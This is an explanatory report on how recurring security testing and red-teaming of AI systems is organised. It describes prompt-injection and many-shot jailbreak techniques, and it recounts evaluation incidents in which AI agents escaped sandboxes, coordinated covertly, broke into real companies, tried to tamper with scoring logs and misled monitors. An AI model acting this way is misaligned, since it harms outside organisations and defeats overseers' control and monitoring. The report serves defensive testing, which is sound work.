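# How recurring security testing of AI systems is organised

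## What a recurring testing programme is

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it, with the owner's consent, to learn what a hostile outsider could make it do. Companies that build or buy AI systems do this, as do specialist contractors and government institutes. A test cycle consists of planning, attacking the system, analysing the results, repairing the system and checking the repair. A testing programme is a standing arrangement to repeat test cycles and carry findings, test cases and lessons from one to the next. Organisations need to repeat the tests because AI systems keep changing after release and a language model can give different answers to the same question, which limits what they can conclude from a single round of attacks.

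### Models, systems and weaknesses

An AI model is software that learned its behaviour from training data and returns a prediction for any input. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts text. An AI system, which is what people use, consists of the model and the programs, databases and permissions around it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) makes roughly the same distinction. It also warns that when an organisation uses a model run by another company, as many do, the whole system is not necessarily secure even if that company has tested its model well.

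Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that reads customer-service emails, searches the order database and issues refunds. It can refund up to 200 dollars on its own, but a member of staff must approve anything larger. The shop rents the model from a supplier and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, which customers normally don't see. The mailbox connection, the order search, the refund tool, the 200-dollar limit and the person who approves larger refunds are all part of the system, and an attacker can target any of them.

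The email itself is the most obvious way to attack the system. A language model receives its system prompt and the user's text as one joined string, and must infer from the wording and any markers which parts are instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the system reads, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. For example, a customer could write a harmless complaint about a late parcel and add below it that head office has already approved a refund of 199 dollars and that the assistant should pay it at once.

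A flaw in ordinary software usually appears every time someone supplies the right input. An AI system given the same email ten times may refuse a refund nine times and grant it once. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times to repeat each attack. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit foundation for software security, recommends reporting how often an attack works rather than a single pass or fail. An AI system therefore has a weakness when a given attack, against a given version and configuration, reaches a harmful goal often enough to matter. That threshold depends on the harm and on how many tries an attacker gets.

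A short test can easily miss a weakness like this. Suppose the injected email works 2 times in 100 and each attempt is independent. If p is the success rate of one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sends ten emails has an 18 per cent chance of seeing the weakness and will most likely report nothing. A fraudster who sends 200 has a 98 per cent chance of at least one refund and can expect about four, worth up to 800 dollars. Real attempts are not quite independent, because an attacker who sees a near miss will reword the email, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

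### Red teaming and its neighbours

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to see whether its safeguards hold. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours, and the National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s.

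There is disagreement about how broadly to define red teaming. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British regulator for online safety, uses the term for prompting a generative model to see whether it produces harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues find this too narrow and want red teams to examine the whole system from its inception, including whether the problem needed AI at all. They are right that the refund assistant should be tested as a whole system, because a tester who only chats with the model may learn that it can be rude and nothing about whether the refund tool pays out. But an exercise with unlimited scope is hard to score and harder to repeat, and a recurring programme needs attacks that testers can run again.

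Penetration testing is the older practice of breaking into networks and applications through flaws in their code and configuration. The OWASP AI Exchange treats it as separate from AI security testing but recommends combining the two, because the tools that an AI system calls are ordinary software with the usual vulnerabilities. A penetration tester could bypass the model and send the refund tool a request for 5,000 dollars. This would show whether the code enforces the limit or whether it exists only in the system prompt, where an injected instruction might override it. The test would not show whether a well-worded email can get the model to request a refund under the limit, such as 199 dollars.

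Benchmark testing gives a model a fixed list of prompts and scores its answers automatically. Ofcom describes a proof-of-concept benchmark from the industry group ML Commons that has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Every model gets the same prompts, so scores can be compared across models. This is hard to do with red-team results, because each red-team test is tailored to one system. However, a benchmark cannot show how a particular shop's assistant handles that shop's refunds, and it is harder to update than a red-team test when attackers change their methods.

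Live monitoring tracks the system in use, for instance through user reports or checks on a random sample of answers. It shows what people are doing to the real system, but it can't reveal an attack that nobody has tried yet. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each vulnerability they report. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran one on its generative features, starting with about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images for participants to try to produce. One of its safety staff was surprised that many participants knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A bounty can turn up vulnerabilities that insiders would never think of, but a lack of reports proves little, because nobody knows where participants looked or how hard they tried.

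One red-team exercise also does not substitute for another. An analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example similar to the refund assistant. A tool that uses prompt injection to make an office assistant leak confidential information by email does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own. The leak involves a malicious attacker, while the destruction involves a well-meaning user. A clean result applies only to the attacker, goal and entry point that the testers chose.

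### Why a result goes stale

A test result describes one version of a system on one date. The model changes when the supplier releases a new version or the shop trains the existing one further, and new abilities can create new weaknesses. Ofcom cites many-shot jailbreaking, which the AI developer Anthropic identified. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, then adds the attacker's real question at the end. It works better once the number of invented exchanges passes a certain point. At the start of 2023 a model could take in about as much text as a long essay, but a little over a year later some could take in several novels. A tester in early 2023 could have done everything right and still missed the attack, because it barely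 fitted into the models of the time.

The shop's staff edit the system prompt. Because the model reads those instructions in the same string as the customer's email, a sentence meant to make the assistant apologise sooner might also make it more willing to pay, and nobody can rule that out by reading the sentence. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists changed system prompts among the reasons to test again, along with further training, altered security measures and drift in the data the system receives.

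Giving an assistant a new tool can increase the harm that existing injections cause. If the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses, an email that could previously cost 200 dollars can now redirect a parcel. Expanding the assistant's permissions can also increase the harm. If the shop raises the refund limit to 500 dollars, the model doesn't change and the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal, for a given attacker, budget and version) may stay the same, but the owner may no longer find that rate acceptable. Under the OWASP AI Exchange's guidance, testers may drop attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, but they should keep those attacks on file in case the context or the organisation's appetite for risk changes.

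The data an AI system uses changes even when nobody decides to change the system. If an assistant searches help pages, old tickets or shared files before it answers, anyone who can write to those sources can plant instructions in them, even with just a comment on a support ticket. Attackers also learn, and the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know every published attack. A list of attacks that was thorough last spring therefore lacks any published since.

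Testers do not have to repeat every test after every change. For systems already in operation, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests testing the subsystems in turn, as security auditors do, or concentrating on particular threats. After a correction to the mailbox login, most results about the refund tool should still hold. A new model version casts doubt on every result that depended on the model's judgement, which for the refund assistant is most of them. An organisation can start the next cycle on a schedule or after a defined event, or it can run attacks continuously.

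### The four stages, and how the guides divide them

A test cycle has four stages, each using the output of the one before. Planning uses a description of the system, the harms that the system's owner fears and the results of earlier cycles to produce a plan. The plan states what the testers may attack, with what goals, and what will count as success. Execution carries out the plan and produces records of every attack and response, with the exact version and settings in use. Evaluation turns the records into findings. A finding is a confirmed weakness with its evidence, conditions, severity and owner. The finding's owner is whoever is responsible for getting it fixed. Remediation uses the findings to produce a changed system and the result of a retest, which checks whether the weakness is gone after the fix.

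A gap early in the chain causes problems later. If testers record that an email obtained a refund but not which model version was running, the developers may be unable to reproduce the problem, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the fix worked. Experts also told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this last step because they are eager to launch. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the problems, fixes them by priority and verifies the fixes.

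Published guides divide this work into different phases. Their predecessor is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues. The American standards institute NIST issued it as SP 800-115 for conventional computer security. Radack's summary in a NIST bulletin lists phases for planning, conducting and evaluating an assessment. The newest guide is the GenAI Red Teaming Manual from OWASP, the foundation behind the AI Exchange. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, names its eight phases and in July 2026 described version 1.0 as a draft open for public comment. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists version 1.0 without calling it a draft. It is unclear whether the comment period has ended, so the eight phases are best treated as provisional.

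| Guide | Planning | Execution | Evaluation | Remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115, Scarfone and colleagues | Planning | Conducting | Evaluating | No separate phase |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, 3 processes with 15 steps | Steps 1–7: launch, budget, plan, test environment, escalation route, risk scenarios, attack scenarios | Steps 8–10: attacks, record keeping, closing temporary accounts and restoring defences | Steps 11–13: analysis, red-team report, final report | Steps 14–15: improvement plan, follow-up |
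| OWASP AI Exchange, 8 steps | Objectives and scope; understanding the system; threats; attack scenarios | Test execution | Risk assessment | Prioritisation and mitigation; validation of fixes |
| OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Manual, 8 phases, after NeuralTrust | Planning and scoping; reconnaissance and fingerprinting; surface mapping | Exploitation; persistence and escalation | Post-exploitation and impact; evaluation and reporting | Post-engagement and remediation |
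| Ofcom, 4 phases | Planning | Running | Analysing | Acting on the results |

The columns do not match every source exactly. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes scenario writing in its second process, along with the attacks. In the OWASP manual, testers already probe the target during reconnaissance, so planning and execution overlap. For example, they use the way the target refuses requests to guess which family of models it runs on.

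The guides differ more on retesting. The OWASP AI Exchange makes it a separate step. The Japan AI Safety Institute would accept a check of the configuration or a review of documents, with renewed red teaming "if necessary". Ofcom includes further testing in its last phase, but no separate check that a fix worked. OWASP's stricter approach is the sound one for a system whose outputs vary, because checking the settings can confirm that a filter is on, but only sending the email again can show whether the filter catches it.

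Five guides agree on the order of the work, but their agreement supports that order less than it appears to. They agree partly because a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair it, and partly because guides draw on earlier ones. The Japanese guide, for instance, refers readers to SP 800-115. The guides also record practitioners' advice rather than measurements of what works.

### What makes a series of tests a programme

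An organisation could test its systems every year for a decade and still have no programme if each team started from scratch. The guides offer less help with connecting one cycle to the next. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) state in the abstract of SP 800-115 that the guide covers only key elements of technical testing, not a comprehensive testing programme. The Japan AI Safety Institute insists that red teaming must not end with the release, but the fifteen steps in its guide describe a single exercise. In step 14, the red team dissolves once management has approved the improvement plan, before anyone has checked the repair. The people who know how the attack worked may soon be busy elsewhere, and their knowledge is lost unless they recorded the attack in enough detail for others to rerun it.

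A recurring programme needs records that remain available when the team changes. These should include open and closed findings and a regression suite, which is a set of past attacks that testers rerun on each new version. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual calls for testers to add successful attacks to the automated pipeline that developers use to release software. The records should also list what nobody tested. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report untested threat categories openly and counts these gaps as findings, so the next round of planning can start from them.

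Suppose that in March the testers send the assistant 50 emails containing injected instructions, and 6 of them get it to issue refunds. The developers add a filter, and in the retest all 50 fail. In September the supplier replaces the model. A team that kept the March emails can send the same 50 again. If 5 succeed, the team knows that the protection has weakened and who owned the original finding. A team without those emails may try other attacks, find nothing and report that the assistant is safe.

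A file of past attacks can also serve as a manual for fraud, which is why the Japan AI Safety Institute asks for strict protection of red-team reports. The file also goes out of date. A regression suite that nobody adds to becomes a private benchmark, as rigid as any other, so the testers in each cycle have to add new attacks as well as rerun old ones.

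## Planning a test cycle

Before testing starts, the organisation has to decide what the testers may touch, which harms they are looking for, whom they imitate, how hard they try and what would make them stop. The Japan AI Safety Institute divides these decisions among the first seven steps of its guide. In step 1, the system's managers or the security department propose the exercise's purpose, schedule, cost and team, and senior management decides whether to go ahead. In step 2, the managers find the money and staff. If they hire an outside firm, they should sign a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting, allows for audits and settles who is liable if something goes wrong. Written approval also protects the testers, because a fraudulent refund request sent as a test looks the same as a real attempt at fraud.

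### What is in scope

The testers start step 3 by collecting diagrams of the system and its network. They trace what text reaches the model and what its output triggers, to learn whether someone who controls that output can attack everything the output reaches. In the refund assistant, text arrives from customers' emails and the order database, and the output can trigger a payment. The testers also record each tool's permissions and any existing defences, such as a filter on incoming emails or a check on outgoing replies.

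The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the scope to cover the whole system, but the shop does not own all of it. The supplier's terms may limit the number of queries, and a test that overloads the supplier's service would hurt its other customers. The payment company and the parcel carrier haven't agreed to any test. The plan therefore needs to list exclusions as well as targets.

Testing the model alone is still useful when the supplier offers a new version. The shop can attack the new version before connecting it to anything and compare it with the old one in an afternoon. This test costs little and can do little damage, but it doesn't cover the refund tool.

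### From harms to attack scenarios

In step 6 the testers write risk scenarios, which describe where in the system a threat lies and what damage could follow. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires them to consider seven areas: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. How much work each area needs depends on the system. The refund assistant needs a good deal of work on privacy because it can look up customers' home addresses, while a system that handles no personal data needs little.

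The scenarios come out of a meeting where the person planning the attacks explains what worries them and how an attacker might go about it. Data scientists and security staff then estimate whether the attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread. Managers and the risk department work out what the business would lose, including sales and reputation. The group keeps the scenarios that seem likely to succeed or would do the most harm.

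One weakness of this procedure is that the group estimates an attack's chances before anyone has tried it. If everyone believes the email filter works, nobody will propose attacks on it. A sensible plan keeps some time free for attacks the group thought unlikely. The Japan AI Safety Institute expects testers to change or add scenarios as they learn more.

In step 7 the testers turn each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios. An attack scenario specifies the environment, the point of entry and the combination of techniques. Testers can build it by following the attack through the system and asking whether the malicious text can get past the checks in front of the model or into a source the model reads, whether it can make the model produce the harmful output, and whether that output gets past the remaining checks and does damage.

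Suppose the risk scenario is that the assistant pays refunds the shop does not owe, up to 200 dollars at a time, until someone notices. In one attack scenario, a stranger opens a customer account and sends an email with hidden instructions. The testers check whether the email filter lets it through, whether the model requests a refund of 199 dollars and whether the refund tool pays it. In another, a warehouse worker who can add notes to orders puts the same instructions in the database. These instructions bypass the email filter, so a team that tested only the first scenario could conclude that the filter works and miss the problem.

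The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has planners list possible attackers early, such as outsiders, ordinary staff, developers or administrators with special privileges. They also note whether each would get in over the internet, from an office or from inside a data centre. Planners choose among these attackers only when they write the attack scenarios. Some harms need no attacker, so the guide also asks for scenarios in which a user comes across harmful information by accident.

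The team will usually have more scenarios than it has time to test. It prioritises them to fit the budget and drops any that raise ethical, legal or social problems. If a dropped scenario carries a high risk, the final report should still include it, because management might otherwise take its absence to mean that the testers found nothing.

### Access, budget and success

Testers can begin with different amounts of knowledge. In black-box testing, they know nothing about the inside of the system. In white-box testing, they have its design and settings, and sometimes the model's internal values. Grey-box testers have part of this information. Planners can choose the level of knowledge separately for each component. For example, a shop that rents its model can give testers its own system prompt and filter rules, but the model itself will normally remain a black box.

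Black-box testing most closely matches the position of an outside fraudster, but it can spend much of the budget discovering things that staff could have explained in an hour. A fraudster may also spend months learning how the assistant reacts, while the testers have perhaps a week. Giving the testers the system prompt partly makes up for this. The attack success rate they measure then applies to a well-informed attacker, and planners should record this so that nobody later compares it with a rate from a black-box test.

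The plan also has to define what counts as a successful attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between showing that an attack might work, giving evidence that it probably would, and confirming that it does. For the refund assistant, testers might reach the weakest level by finding that it uses a version of a component with a known flaw. At the middle level, the model requests a refund but the testers stop the request before it reaches the tool. At the strongest, money arrives in a test account. The strongest level is worth the extra work here because the refund tool might reject some of the model's requests, so counting requests alone could exaggerate the danger.

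The budget limits which success rates a clean result can rule out. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can rule out a success rate p with 95 per cent confidence when (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of that result, is at most 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. Ruling out 2 per cent takes 149 emails, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299. These figures apply to one fixed email, and each new wording needs its own series. Testing five attacks at the 1 per cent level, each with a single wording, takes about 1,500 emails, which the supplier's query limit may not allow.

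Planners should leave time between the end of the attacks and the release date. If testers finish the day before release, the developers can't fix what they found without delaying the release.

### Where the test runs

Testers can attack the live system, a staging copy of it, or the developers' own environment. The live system gives the most realistic results, but the attacks may slow it down for customers. If the system learns from what users type, it may also learn from the attacks, so the team must agree beforehand how to restore it. A staging copy avoids most of these problems, but its results may differ from those on the live system.

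In step 4 the testers obtain accounts, access keys and logs, and warn everyone the attacks could affect. The Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests excluding the exercise from monitoring or suppressing alerts where necessary, since attacks can flood security staff with warnings. This is reasonable when a person is typing emails to a refund assistant, but dangerous when the system under test can itself break into computers, because those alerts may be the only sign that the test has spread. Planners therefore have to arrange containment, which means keeping the effects of a test within systems whose owners have agreed to it.

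In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its containment had failed while it was running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools, and each ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and many used the same login for it. Agents used the store to leave each other messages and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

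The agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as set. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 workers of its dataset service, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at another, unnamed company and broke into a customer's application on the hosting service Modal, but not Modal's own platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

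*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that AI agents coordinated on a shared message board. It is based on six days that two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, there were about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Separate sandboxes are of limited use if they all connect to the same service. Planners should also keep scores and logs where the tested model can't change them.

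OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

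In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company with a website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

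Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external evaluations under new rules. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must by default use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and must verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also check that each task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another.

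The new rules also require partners to list in the prompt what the model may attack and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. The evidence for relying on such wording is mixed. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes reruns of parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Clear limits take little effort to write and sometimes help, but the network must contain the model even if it ignores them.

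In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. METR is to investigate independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced access to its models for six METR employees, who may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report METR published on 5 November is separate from that investigation and concerns Anthropic's use of AI in research. The account of causes above is therefore Anthropic's own.

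Some tests need an internet connection, so planners cannot always cut off access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test where testers had deliberately given it internet access. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

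The shop has a milder version of the problem. Its staging copy might still contain the key to the live payment account, or its made-up customers might have real people's email addresses. An engineer can check both in a few minutes before the test starts.

### When to stop and whom to tell

In step 5 the testers agree on an escalation flow, which sets out whom they contact when something unexpected happens and who decides what to do. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks them to settle the criteria for stopping or continuing, the damage they expect and the procedure for repairing it. An organisation that already has such a procedure for security incidents can use it. The flow must also cover a real attack during the exercise, which staff might dismiss as part of the test, and the discovery of a flaw so serious that people need to hear of it before the report is ready.

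OpenAI had monitoring and on-call staff, but they did not stop the test in time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store to send messages and move through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity brought the store down on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the store, and they took it offline. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

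Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes more cautiously that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The sequence of events supports Axios' harsher reading, at least for the restart. By 5 July responders had evidence of a serious compromise, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. A plan needs a rule for restarting as well as one for stopping, and fixing only the route the agents used should not be enough to allow a restart.

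OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is building tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It is also defining who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

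A stop rule also depends on what the monitor watches. OpenAI relies heavily on software that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Both companies tested monitors on incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching a new one. Planners would do well to include some stop conditions that don't depend on the model's explanations, such as a connection to any address outside the test network.

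### What a later cycle takes in

Planners base the first test cycle on system diagrams and guesses. For later cycles, they also have the open findings, the regression suite and a list of what the previous cycle left untested. They need a record of every change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions and data since that cycle. The Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests using newly reported attack methods, real cases of damage and the results of other organisations' red teaming where these are available.

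Incidents deserve particular attention because they show what earlier plans left out. For example, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going outside its scope. It has now added such a task to its pre-release tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to the real world, because the models correctly described the setting as simulated before acting.

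An organisation can only plan around the incidents it has found. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and the company did not discover a fourth incident until August. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Containment also needs a new check each time. OpenAI warns that several small, seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap in a network that was secure when last checked.

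The refund assistant's September cycle follows the supplier's replacement of the model, and its plan could run as follows. The testers may attack a staging copy of the assistant, including its mailbox, system prompt, order search and refund tool. They may not attack the live system or the payment company, and they may send only ordinary queries to the supplier's servers. They try to obtain refunds that the shop does not owe or another customer's address, and an attack succeeds if the refund tool records a payment or a reply contains the wrong customer's address. They act first as a stranger with an email account and then as a warehouse worker who can edit order notes, and they know the system prompt and the filter rules. Before the first email, an engineer verifies that the copy's customers are invented, that it can send mail only to addresses the shop controls and that it pays into an account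 that moves no real money. The testers send each of the 50 emails from March ten times and then four new attacks 300 times each, making 1,700 attempts over five days. They stop if any message or payment leaves the staging copy, if the live service slows down or if anyone suspects a real attack. The engineer on duty can end the test alone, but only the head of security can restart it. If the testers find an attack that would also work on the live assistant, within the hour they phone the head of customer service, who can require staff approval for every refund until the developers have fixed the problem.

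## Running the attacks

Once management has approved the plan and an engineer has checked the staging copy, the testers can start. For each attempt, a person or a program comes up with an attack, delivers it to the system, records the response and uses the result to choose the next attempt. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. An organisation can use human testers, replay a fixed suite of stored attacks, or use an automated attacker, a program that writes new attacks and revises them when they fail.

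The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends combining these methods. In step 8 of its guide, testers first use a tool to send a wide range of published attacks to the model to see which techniques work. They then build the successful techniques into a written procedure for each attack scenario and run the procedures against the whole system. This order saves work because scenarios often share a technique, which testers then need to find only once. For example, a technique that makes the refund assistant disregard its system prompt could help to obtain either a refund or another customer's address.

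### Human testers

A tester who works by hand starts with a goal, such as getting a refund the shop does not owe, and a guess about what might persuade the assistant to pay it. The tester sends an email to the staging mailbox, then reads the reply and the record of tool calls. If the assistant looks up the order and asks for a photograph of the damaged goods, the tester knows that the email got past the filter and that the missing photograph is the next obstacle, and can write another email to get around it. A program working through a fixed list would move on to an unrelated attack.

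People can also combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft carried out between 2021 and October 2024. In one operation, the testers wrote prompt injections in a language with little training text to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They used another injection to make the system write a program that called those functions, then ran the program and extracted users' private data. They wrote all the injections by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work as well as ones that use a model's internal values to calculate the most effective input. This helps the shop, because its supplier would not reveal those values.

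Manual testing is slow, and its results depend on who does it. Two testers with the same plan may try different emails, so one may succeed where the other finds nothing. Few people would have the patience to send the same email 300 times. The work can also be unpleasant when it involves violent or abusive material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away and get mental health support.

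The account comes from Microsoft's own red team and does not include separate counts of the weaknesses found by people and by tools. It shows that skilled people can find complicated attacks, but it does not show that automated tools would have missed them.

### Fixed suites

With a fixed suite, a program delivers prewritten attacks. For the refund assistant, it restores the staging copy to a known state, sends a stored email, waits for the assistant to finish and saves the exchange. A simple rule then checks whether the refund tool recorded a payment. The program has to restore the copy before every attempt because, if the first email obtains a refund, the tool may reject a second refund on the same order. The suite would then record the other nine attempts as failures for reasons unrelated to the model.

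A suite allows comparisons between cycles and can cover far more known attacks than a person could type. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. PyRIT can convert a stored prompt into other forms, send it and score the answer. However, more variants do not always mean better coverage. A small model may pass a test with an encoded instruction because it cannot read the encoding, even if it has no protection against the attack.

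An automated suite runs only the attacks that someone has put in it. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that automated tools don't handle attacks specific to one system, and treats their results as preparation for manual work. For example, a general suite would not include an instruction that a warehouse worker hides in an order note. The tools also report many false successes, so an expert has to check each reported success.

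How the attacks were selected also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but did not transfer to any closed-source model. If the shop rents a closed-source model, it could run all 95, see no successes and learn very little, because the researchers chose attacks that fail on such models.

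### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually a language model itself. The tester gives it a goal, a description of the target and a maximum number of attempts. The attacker writes an attack, such as an email, another program delivers it and the grader scores the result, often on a scale from 0 to 1 so that a near miss gets some credit. The attacker then receives its earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new one. Some methods produce several versions at once, drop the weakest and develop the rest. In others, the attacker holds a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually moves towards the goal. The search ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Developers can also train a model specifically for this work, as OpenAI did to test its browser agent.

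An adaptive attack is one designed or revised against the particular defence under test. Human testers can adapt their attacks in this way, unlike a fixed test suite. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The researchers first optimise an attack against ordinary text, then try the same attack as an image, and finally optimise attacks directly against images. Without the last step, they would learn only whether the defence stops attacks designed for ordinary text.

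Automated attackers are useful when an attack takes more patience than a person has. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a chatbot connected to a cinema's database, which contained one forbidden table. An automated session tried 613 variations of its request without success before the 614th worked. The chatbot's reply began with a refusal but then listed the table's contents, so a grader that looked only for a refusal would have recorded another failure.

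An automated attacker pursues only the goal it receives, and it learns from the grader's mistakes. If the grader looks for the words "your refund is approved", the attacker may find emails that get the assistant to write those words without paying a refund. If the assistant also reveals a stranger's address, a grader that checks only for refunds will miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model graders work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that AI attackers sometimes find routes that experts had not considered, but only after people with the right skills have tuned the attackers' instructions.

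### Evidence on people and automation

Mulla and colleagues compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a public practice site run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Their data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical challenge, the player tries to get hidden text out of a program built on a language model, either by typing into a chat window or by sending requests from code. People who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand.

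This does not show that programs write better attacks, because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions only 8. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels and had language models judge the likely cases. The number of attempts therefore helped determine which sessions counted as automated, and it probably also affected their success. Players were not randomly assigned to a method, and those who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined.

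Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should come up with attacks and programs should try variations. This is plausible, but their figures don't clearly support it. Players who used only automation solved 76.9 per cent of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1 per cent. This may be because people turned to automation after failing by hand, so the combined group faced harder challenges.

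Speed is hard to compare for similar reasons. The median successful manual attack took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6 minutes. The researchers call the manual attacks 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of those medians is nearly 8. As they acknowledge, few people would write a program to solve a puzzle that takes them a couple of minutes by hand. The study supports the narrower conclusion that persistence often works and that a program can supply a lot of it.

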